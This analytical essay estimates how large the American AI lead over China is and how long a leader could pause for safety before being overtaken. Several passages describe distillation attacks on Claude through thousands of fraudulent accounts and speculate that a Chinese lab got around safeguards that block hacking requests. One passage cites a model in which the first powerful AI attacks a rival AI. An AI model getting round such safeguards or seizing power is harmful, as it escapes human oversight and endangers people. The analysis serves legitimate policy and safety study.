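The public version of a model can also be weaker than the one its developer uses. Anthropic built Fable 5 to pass some risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, so part of the leader's score came from the older model. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with such safeguards switched off, which is one reason to trust their comparison more than the public rankings.

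For a developer considering a pause, the internal lead is probably the one to use. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the developer's own models will do that work, whether or not it has released them. The public lead still matters for distillation, because a follower can only copy the outputs of models it can access. Anthropic has said it has internal models better than Mythos, but outsiders don't know how much better they are, or what unreleased models Chinese companies have.

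### Computing power

Computing power has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score, and developers can't raise it by training a model for the test. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending around a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips and paying about 60% more for the same computing power, which would mean that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much computing power. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also puts the United States ahead in deploying advanced computing power as of May 2026. The estimated shares are for 2024, and chip supplies have grown a great deal since then.

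The ratio of computing power depends heavily on who is compared. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. Google's advantage over DeepSeek was about fifteen to one, three times as large as America's advantage over China. But if China put two-thirds of its chips into a single national project, that project would have 10% of the world total, compared with the 15% to 20% the group expected for the largest American project. The ratio would then be only 1.5 or 2 to one.

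A government could change the second of these ratios without buying more chips, by ordering its companies to share. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would do this by 2027, which is largely why it expected a lag of only three to six months despite the five-to-one ratio. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) shows little sign of this so far. It describes dozens of Chinese companies building their own models and competing fiercely. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. If others can do the same, counts of advanced Western chips will understate China's computing power.

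### Countries and companies

Gul describes the US frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI have been trading the lead. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on many tests at launch. Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the two models tied on the Artificial Analysis index and that Astra scored higher on Epoch's index.

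Anthropic retook the lead on November 9, 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that the model had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than four months of progress. But on November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied Fable 5.2. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in about a week, so GPT-6.2 Astra was presumably close to finished when Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic was briefly months ahead of OpenAI on public scores, but its real lead may have been a few days or nothing.

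So a country can be months ahead of another even if none of its companies is months ahead of its closest domestic rival. If Anthropic alone had stopped in mid-November, the United States would have kept its lead over China, because OpenAI had a model just as good. But Anthropic would have fallen behind as soon as OpenAI released anything better. The evidence supports a public lead of at most about zero to a few weeks for either company over the other. Neither could spend the United States' four-to-nine-month lead over China on safety unless the other, and probably Google, agreed.

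Comparing countries also takes more than comparing each one's best model. Gul suggests that different Chinese companies may overtake the leading American developers in different areas, without any one company ever beating them on every measure. ByteDance's Seedance, for example, is already one of the most capable AI video generators. American developers could therefore be ahead of the best all-round Chinese model and still have no lead in a particular field. If one Chinese company falls behind, there are many others to take its place, so an American pause would have to allow for whichever was moving fastest.

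## How long could a leader stop before it is overtaken?

The earlier calculations for Alder assumed that Birch would need six months to repeat Alder's last six months of progress. If Birch makes part of its progress by copying Alder, it will need longer, because once Alder stops, Birch has less left to copy each month. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project applied this reasoning to countries. It put the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimated, without giving a calculation, that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

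### The last few points take longest

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this reasoning into a formula. The follower advances each month by

a + δG

where a is what it gains from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that it closes each month through diffusion. While both sides are moving, the leader keeps reopening the gap. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed. Starting from G₀, it is

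G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

after t months. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. To compare T* with the calendar lead, suppose the follower had been keeping pace until then. It was moving at a + δG₀, so its lag in months was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing one by the other leaves a formula that contains only u:

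T* ÷ calendar lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

If the follower copies nothing, u is zero and its catch-up time equals its lag. The more it copies, the longer its catch-up time is relative to its lag. Gan used the formula to work backwards from a twelve-month catch-up time to the amount of copying it would imply.

| Calendar lead | Catch-up time | Ratio | u | Copying's share of the follower's progress |
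|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

Alder and Birch fit the middle row if Birch would need a year to close its seven-point gap after Alder stops. Until then, both gain about 1.17 index points a month. Only 0.24 points of Birch's monthly gain would come from its own research, and the rest would come from copying about 13% of the gap each month.

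| Months since Alder stopped | Gap in points | Birch's speed in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.24 |

Birch takes a year to catch up, but it closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. So the extra time that Alder gets from Birch's dependence on copying comes mostly at the end, when Alder has little lead left. That time is of little use if Alder wants to stay clearly in front. If it has to keep five of its seven points, for example, it can stop for about eight and a half weeks, barely more than the seven weeks it had when Birch was moving at a steady pace.

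In the last months, Alder would also be unable to tell from its index score whether it was still ahead. After nine months the gap is less than a point, which is well within the index's margin of error.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader can also keep moving at a lower speed, which Gan calls ν (nu). The gap then drifts towards the level at which the leader's progress exactly offsets the follower's:

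G* = (ν − a)/δ

If ν is at least as large as a, this level is zero or higher, and the follower never overtakes the leader. Copying can't take the follower past the leader, because there is nothing left to copy once it has caught up. For Alder the threshold is 0.24 points a month, about a fifth of its old pace. If Alder slowed to a tenth of its old pace, Birch would pass it after about 16 months.

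Alder can stay above the threshold and still lose much of the time it would have if it later needed to stop. At half its old pace, it never loses the lead, but the gap shrinks from seven points to 2.6 (by 63%). The catch-up time falls from twelve months to less than seven (by 44%), and the calendar lead from six months to four and a half (by 25%). A leader that tracked only its calendar lead would therefore badly underestimate what it had given up.

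Gan's full model adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up AI research. At full speed, the leader uses half its computing power to make models more capable, but it needs to use only 0.86% to avoid ever being overtaken. This is because the follower's research, at the same capability and date, runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, and Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The leader can therefore match the follower's speed with less than 2% of the computing power it uses for research at full speed. A leader that used 0.5% of its total computing power would lose its lead after about 20 months. One that used 5%, the limit in the AI Futures Project's proposal, would keep its lead, but at the worst point the follower would be only four and a half months from catching up.

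### More chips and stronger followers

A follower's catch-up time can shrink even when the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both sides stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and the follower later restarts alone. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months, so research speed at a given level of capability doubles every year. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it restarts immediately, 8.6 months if it restarts after a year, and 5.7 months if it restarts after two. Neither side's models improve during the pause, so every capability measure would show the same lead throughout. Gan uses this result mainly to study how long a joint pause could last.

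A follower that does more of its own research also catches up sooner. Gan kept the lag at six months and replaced copying with research. The second column of the table uses the square-root rule to convert the strength of that research into computing power.

| Copying's share of progress | Computing power behind the follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
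|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 50% | 6.0 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The follower in the last row can catch up in less time than its lag because the leader made the same progress with fewer chips than either of them has now. Its catch-up time after two years is about five weeks.

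Making copying harder for a given follower lengthens the time it needs to catch up. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Followers that copy more take longer to catch up in the table because the rows compare different kinds of follower, all equally far behind. A follower that has kept up without copying must be good at research, so it catches up sooner when the leader stops.

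### Is a year the right figure?

Gan's main example assumes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project. The 81% share for copying follows from these assumptions and others about how research speeds up, so it is not separate evidence that China copies a great deal and can't be used to confirm the twelve-month estimate. Gan calls the share "model-implied rather than directly measured". It is also sensitive to the assumed catch-up time. With a six-month lead, the simple formula gives a share of 80% if catching up takes twelve months, but 45% if it takes eight.

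Estimates of computing power offer a rough independent check. By the AI Futures Project's own figures, China had about a fifth as many advanced AI chips as the United States in 2024. This is close to the 18% row, where the catch-up time is seven and a half months. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, which would be nearer the 7% row and nine months. The catch-up time would reach a full year only if Chinese research were as slow as it would be with 1.7% of American computing power.

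That is possible. China's chips are spread over dozens of companies that presumably repeat many of the same experiments, so the national total may overstate what any one of them can do. China's access to foreign chips could also shrink. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter export controls, argues that closing the loopholes on chips and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But on present estimates of computing power, a six-month American lead seems more likely to allow a stop of seven and a half to nine months than one of twelve.

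### How much do followers copy?

The National Security Agency and two other American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes an American official who considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

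The volume of copying is large. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only 150,000. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* adds 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over about six weeks in the spring. Both counts come from Anthropic, which is the accuser.

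In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch, enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

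One reason for doubt is that distillation helps most early in teaching a model to reason. Developers first train the model on a stronger model's worked answers, then switch to reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems itself and learns from the results. Another company's outputs can't replace the model's own attempts in this second stage. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation matters less as developers put more into reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. If so, copying may depend less on the size of the gap than Gan's formula assumes.

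Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* and expects that cutting Chinese developers off from distillation wouldn't slow them much. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write worked solutions, as American companies do. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback, which would be worse for independent start-ups than for large technology companies with their own data.

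On the other side, Chris McGuire argues in CFR's *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition* that distillation lets a company recover a significant part of an enormously expensive training process at almost no cost. An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) shows that the benefit can be large but varies between tests. A small open model trained only on questions and answers scored 3% on a test of school mathematics. Adding reasoning from leading American models to the training data raised the score to between 52% and 55%. On harder competition problems, the same method raised the score from 11% to at most 16%. A small model's gains on two tests are weak evidence of what a frontier developer would gain, but they show why companies try so hard to get the reasoning as well as the answers.

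Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful for Gan's model because it is in units of computing power. From several cases, including small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, Epoch concluded that distillation might let a company match broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. It called the evidence patchy. For copying to supply 81% of a follower's progress, it would have to multiply the follower's speed by more than five, which under the square-root rule is equivalent to having about 29 times as much computing power. A fourfold saving would double the follower's speed, so copying would supply 50% of its progress. A tenfold saving would raise that share to 68%. The conversion is crude, since saving computing power on training isn't the same as speeding up research, but it also suggests a catch-up time of less than a year.

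Kimi K3 is something like a natural experiment on copying, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Claude would collect few examples of that skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why the model did so much worse at hacking than on standard tests. Or Moonshot may simply have cared less about hacking. Z.ai reported a much better score on ExploitBench in August, so it had either got around the safeguards or made most of the progress without copying.

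### Algorithms and stolen models

Followers also copy methods, and sometimes they only need to learn that a method works. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release in September 2024 showed rivals that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI gives a similar example from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

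A leader that stops produces no more demonstrations of this kind, which supports Gan's assumption that copying fades. But the follower keeps what it has already learned. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation can improve the starting point for a company's later research, especially as AI takes over more of that research. Some of the benefit of copying would then last after the leader stops, because the follower's own research would be faster.

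Epoch AI doubts that shared methods alone can offset a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, partly because leaders can learn from followers too. American companies can study open Chinese models, and Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques. A follower also has to test what it copies and then train a model, which might take three months by itself. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy other companies' results.

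The formula doesn't account for theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A government that stole the leader's best model would close the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a determined state, and Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach in which someone took proprietary data from a major AI company. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) cites the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies. None of these accounts describes the theft of a leading model's weights, so there is no record from which to estimate how likely it is.

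The risk of theft can even favour slowing down. If a leader's security is poor but improving, racing ahead may only produce a better model for someone else to steal. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead later.

### What if the follower gets lucky?

Gan's follower makes smooth progress from its own research, but real research produces surprises. Epoch AI points out that companies short of computing power have more reason to gamble on unusual methods that might save a lot of it. It does not rule out a breakthrough that makes up for the shortage. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 moved competition from chips towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate rather than follow. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), OpenAI's Dean Ball thinks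 Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to explain.

The effect on Alder depends on when Birch gets lucky. If a discovery doubles the speed of Birch's own research on the day Alder stops, the catch-up time falls from twelve months to about eight. A one-off jump of two index points on that day would shorten the catch-up time by only two months. But after about the first six months, the same jump would put Birch in front immediately, because the remaining gap would be less than two points. The American frontier rose by three points in one day in April 2026, so a jump of this size is quite ordinary. To be safe against such a jump, a leader could stop for about six months, which is no longer than its calendar lead.

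One reply is that breakthroughs usually come from companies with plenty of computing power. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models and reasoning models, among other advances, and notes that testing new ideas takes a lot of chips. Anthropic makes the same argument. This makes a Chinese breakthrough less likely than an American one at any given time, but only while American companies are working, because they won't make breakthroughs if they have all stopped.

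The AI Futures Project instead replies that the United States can speed up again if China is about to take the lead. This is a good answer to slow, visible progress. It is weaker against a sudden jump, or against a model that a Chinese company has trained but not released, because the leader has to notice the change and restart before its catch-up time runs out.

*America First*, a post on the blog mtslive, points out that if China's progress depends on American models, China is less likely to take over if America slows down. Yet some people who argue against slowing down claim both that China depends on American models and that it would take over. The post admits that nobody knows what share of Chinese progress depends on American models.

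A leader can also be overtaken and still win. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower continues at full speed and passes it after 12. The leader is still first to reach AI that beats top human experts, less than four months after restarting, because the follower has had nothing to copy since it took the lead. This result assumes the same slow follower as the one-year estimate. If China did more of its own research, it would overtake sooner and be harder to pass again.

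## How much of its lead must a leader keep?

The margins that Alder had to keep in the earlier examples (two months, a factor of 1.5, five index points) were arbitrary. To choose a required margin properly, a leader has to ask what it would lose if the follower passed it. A prize may go only to whoever reaches some final milestone first. Or being ahead may matter at every moment, so that even a few months in second place would be harmful. Or the leader may only need to be strong enough to deter an attack, which it might manage from behind.

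### Finishing first or staying ahead

A leader may be able to stop for much longer if it only has to finish first than if it has to stay ahead the whole time. In the 36-month stop that Gan simulated, the leader falls behind but still finishes first. By the model's equations, the follower is ahead from month 12 until about month 38. When the leader restarts, the follower is about a fifth of the way from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts. The leader has 64 times as many chips as when it stopped, so it covers the whole distance in 3.6 months instead of 18.

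This puts the leader in second place for about 26 months, which matters if it wants to stay ahead the whole time but not if it only wants to finish first.

The next table compares the longest stop under each aim when all followers start six months behind. Gan reports the catch-up times in the middle column but not the figures in the last column, which follow from the same equations.

| Computing power behind the follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Longest stop without falling behind | Longest stop while still finishing first |
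|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 12 months | 46 months |
| 18% | 7.6 months | 24 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 13 months |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

If the follower is equally strong, the two aims allow equally long pauses, because a leader that falls behind can't catch up again. The longest pauses are also the riskiest, because the leader must rush through the whole takeoff at the end. They make sense only if the safety work it did during the pause still applies to much stronger systems.

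In a separate analysis of agreements to pause, Gan treats falling behind as a loss in itself, because the country ahead might be able to use a temporary lead before either side finishes. Gan also tries assuming that a lead becomes decisive only after six, nine, 12 or 18 months of full-speed progress, but the model can't show which of these assumptions is right.

Anthropic wants democracies to be ahead at every moment. It expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line, and it thinks a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. It gives the example of Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese company had built that model first, China's government would have had access to it first. Anthropic's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months. It doesn't call this a minimum, but if the United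 States treated it as one, it would have no lead to spare now, because it is only four to nine months ahead.

### Deterring from behind

A country that only wants to deter an attack may not need a lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Many of China's nuclear systems, like those of the United States and Russia, are not connected to networks, and cyberattacks or AI-directed attacks could not easily disable them. If they are right, either the United States or China could fall some way behind in AI and still be safe from conquest.

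The 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, takes the opposite view. It suggests that a leader in AI could "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria", for example with an impenetrable missile defence, and that robot factories could build interceptors by the million. Deterrence would then fail once the leader's defences outgrew the other side's arsenal. That might take a long lead, so a country slightly behind could still deter the leader, but not if the gap kept growing.

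A very long lead could also provoke an attack. Arbel and Tokson point out that if one country seemed close to a weapon that would make its rival defenceless, the rival might decide to strike first rather than wait.

### From strength to the chance of winning

A contest function is a formula that turns the two sides' strengths, x and y, into each side's chance of winning. In the ratio form, the first side's chance is

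x^m/(x^m + y^m)

and in the difference form it is

1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

The parameters m and k set how much greater strength helps. Suppose Alder has a strength of 12 and Birch has 4. With m at 1, the ratio form gives Alder a 75% chance, and the difference form gives the same result if k is about 0.137.

Now suppose both sides become ten times stronger, so Alder has 120 and Birch has 40. The ratio form still gives Alder a 75% chance. The difference form now gives Alder a 99.998% chance, because the gap has grown from 8 to 80.

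The two forms differ just as much in the margin they require. If Alder is at 120 and wants to keep its 75% chance, Birch can be no higher than 40 under the ratio form but can reach 112 under the difference form. If strength doubles every 3.8 months, as Alder's task length does, the first margin is six months and the second is about eleven days. Alder's lead is six months, so it can spend none of it under the ratio form and almost all of it under the difference form.

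This result assumes that k stays the same as both sides grow. If an extra unit of strength matters only a tenth as much once both sides have ten times as much strength, Alder's chance under the difference form returns to 75%.

Choosing between the ratio form and the difference form is partly a choice of scale, because the ratio form is equivalent to the difference form applied to the logarithm of strength. Points on Epoch's index behave roughly like the logarithm of task length, so a contest that depends on the difference in points depends roughly on the ratio of task lengths.

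### When both sides can hold back

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compared the two forms. Economists had mostly used the ratio form, in which a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any effort at all. Hirshleifer thought this suited something like a battle on open ground, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He thought the difference form suited conflicts where the loser has places of refuge, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted, so that a side that gives up may still keep something.

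The two forms also differ on whether restraint can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 100, and each pays for its own effort. If neither makes any effort, each gets 50.

Under the ratio form, a side that spends 1 while the other spends nothing wins the whole prize of 100 and is left with 99. Each side therefore has a strong reason to start spending if the other doesn't, whatever the size of the prize. Under the difference form with k at 0.04, spending 10 while the other side spends nothing raises a side's chance of winning only from 50% to about 60%. That increases its expected winnings by slightly less than the 10 it spent, so both sides do best by spending nothing.

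This peace holds only if the prize is no larger than 4/k, which is 100 here. Above that, a little extra effort brings in more than it uses up. With a prize of 200, an effort of 10 would add almost 20 to a side's expected winnings, so both sides would start competing. If AI will decide which country dominates the world, as some people expect, the prize is enormous, and even the difference form gives little reason to expect restraint.

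Under the difference form, there can also be an equilibrium in which only one side spends anything. In Hirshleifer's example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still keeps a 6.7% share. This can't be an equilibrium under the ratio form, because if the second side spent nothing, the first could always spend a little less and still win everything.

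A leader that pauses AI development keeps its chips and existing systems, so a pause isn't the same as zero effort in these models. Even under the ratio form, a small step by the follower wouldn't win it everything. The comparison is more relevant to deciding whether to start a new race, such as one to build AI weapons, than to a leader with years of accumulated strength.

### When a lead in months is enough

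In some contests, what matters is how long each side needs to act. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future, assume that the first powerful AI attacks the next one as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

They describe this as a contest function whose inputs are times. In one of their examples, taking the units as days, an attack needs about 30 days to prepare and a defence about three, each with some uncertainty. If the second AI is 15 days behind, the first AI's attack has a 0.3% chance of success. The chance rises to 50% with a lag of 27 days and 99.7% with a lag of 39 days, so a longer lead would add almost nothing.

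A former leader could use the same formula to work out how far it can fall behind. In this example it is fairly safe at 15 days but not at 27. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think is fairly likely, no lag is safe. They think so partly because small investments in hacking seem to favour the attacker. Their model concerns AIs that act for themselves, so it fits countries only if an attack could permanently disable a rival and an early enough defence could prevent it. They also think humanity would probably be safer with several such AIs than with one, so they would prefer shorter leads.

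### Can a temporary lead become permanent?

Falling behind for a year is much worse if the new leader can then pull away for good. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the leader has advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could reach that position through economic growth alone. As with AI capability, a leader in output pulls away in relative terms only if growth is faster than exponential.

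The leader would need more than half of the world's output, because otherwise everyone else could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, which might mean refusing profitable sales abroad.

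Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled when a lead would grow by itself. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy in three things:

- technology, or how good their AI is
- deployment, or how widely they use it
- hardware, or how much computing capacity they have to run it

A fourth gap, in other capital, matters when investment is slow to respond. Each gap is a difference between logarithms, so a constant gap means a constant ratio. The leader starts with a temporary advantage, and the question is whether the gaps close once it fades.

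A lead can keep growing in three ways. The most direct is self-improvement, where better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap widens by itself, even as rivals copy the leader.

Growth can also come from what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, even if each gap would shrink on its own. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Let β be the strength of the first effect and ρ (rho) the strength of the second, and let d₁ and d₂ be the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would otherwise shrink. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

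β × ρ > d₁ × d₂

Suppose each gap would halve in five years on its own, a rate of about 0.14 a year. Then β and ρ need to be only about 0.15 each for the lead to grow.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use AI more widely, and learn more from it. If μ (mu) is the effect of extra income on the hardware gap and d₃ is the rate at which that gap would otherwise shrink, the lead grows if

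β × μ > d₁ × (d₃ − μ)

A shortage of chips can therefore protect a leader that has the money to buy them.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The leader's and follower's economies converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the lead was also self-reinforcing, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

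In this model, lengthening the initial advantage from 3 to 24 months raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 42% to 60% but hardly changed how often the economies converged. A longer head start therefore makes a runaway lead larger but rarely determines whether one occurs.

The model's conditions for a lasting lead are more useful than these percentages, which aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew the strength of self-improvement evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it.

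The simulations also suggest that recovering from second place would be much harder with self-improvement. Once the leader was five times richer, Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improvement, but in only 12% with it. A country that expects self-improvement soon therefore has much more reason to protect its lead than one that expects gradual progress.

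### Leaky knowledge and no finish line

Arbel and Tokson think leads in AI bring only small and temporary benefits, because followers soon learn what the leader knows and users switch easily between similar products. They argue that a military race has no finish line, so a country could win it for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. Nobody who talks about "winning" openly proposes any of these. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement could in principle produce a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and think competitors would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves.

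Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography (used to make the most advanced chips). They attribute these leads to the factories, capital and practical manufacturing knowledge involved, and argue that advances in AI spread more easily.

But a lead in AI also depends on physical resources. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues that a follower that matches the leader's models may still be behind in using them, and certainly doesn't get the leader's infrastructure. Arbel and Tokson themselves expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final bottlenecks, though they think China may have the advantage in some of these. So a lead could last even if knowledge leaks, but it might not belong to whoever has the best model.

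Leaks may also be too slow to matter in a takeoff. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that people would still leak and spy at a human pace even if the leader's progress became 100 times faster. If a secret then took six months to get out, the leader would have made what used to be 50 years of progress in the meantime. This is a good argument where followers depend on people for secrets, but it doesn't cover the theft of a finished model.

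The record so far partly supports both sides. Measured in months, the American lead over China hasn't clearly grown since 2023, which is what one would expect if knowledge leaks. But Sytsma's model measures gaps by ratios, and the same lead in months is now a larger ratio of task lengths than it was in early 2025. Task length isn't the same as economic productivity, so this doesn't show that a runaway lead has begun, but a steady lead in months doesn't prove that the United States could fall behind and easily recover.

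## What does safety cost a leader, and what does the time buy?

A leader that knows its required margin can spend the rest of its lead on safety. Some safety measures take time, some take chips, and some make the AI weaker. There is no fixed rate for converting between time, chips and capability, so a leader has to work out how much of each it would give up, in separate units, before adding them up.

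### Three kinds of cost

Suppose Alder is considering three measures:

- a three-month evaluation of its best model, during which it stops work on stronger ones
- moving a quarter of its research chips to safety work for a year
- a safer design that scores three points lower on the index

The evaluation delays Alder by three months however fast AI is progressing. If Birch keeps to Alder's old pace, Alder's lead falls from six months to three. At 14 points a year, Alder loses 3.5 points of its lead, but it would lose seven if AI were progressing twice as fast.

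If Alder had four times as many research chips as Birch before moving the chips, it now has three times as many. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, again assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so having a quarter fewer chips slows Alder's research by only 13%. Alder therefore loses 1.6 months over the year.

The safer design directly reduces capability. The AI Futures Project mentions such designs, including AI that can do long chains of reasoning only in a form people can follow. Losing three points of capability equals losing about two and a half months at the current pace, or half that if the pace doubles.

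| Measure | Cost at the current pace | Cost if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month evaluation | 3 months, or 3.5 points | 3 months, or 7 points |
| A quarter of research chips for a year | 1.6 months, or 1.9 points | 1.6 months, or 3.8 points |
| Design that scores three points lower | 2.6 months, or 3 points | 1.3 months, or 3 points |

At the current pace, Alder could take any two of these measures and still be ahead, but all three would delay it by 7.2 months. If it has to keep a two-month lead, it can take only one. These figures assume that Birch doesn't slow down when it has less to copy, so they are somewhat pessimistic.

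The effect on Alder's lead also depends on how it organises the work. If it evaluates every new model for three months before starting on the next, the second evaluation uses up the rest of its lead. If it trains the next model during the evaluation, every release comes three months late, but the delay doesn't accumulate.

Some safer designs would sacrifice far more than three points. The AI Futures Project wants companies to have a reason to coordinate on AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. If computing power doubles every six months, it would take about 20 months of growth to make up for that lost efficiency. Alder could adopt such a method only if Birch did too.

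### Does a cost of 1% or 2% matter?

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argued that the safety rules under discussion would cost far too little to matter. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, and training the next generation of models $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He allowed another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

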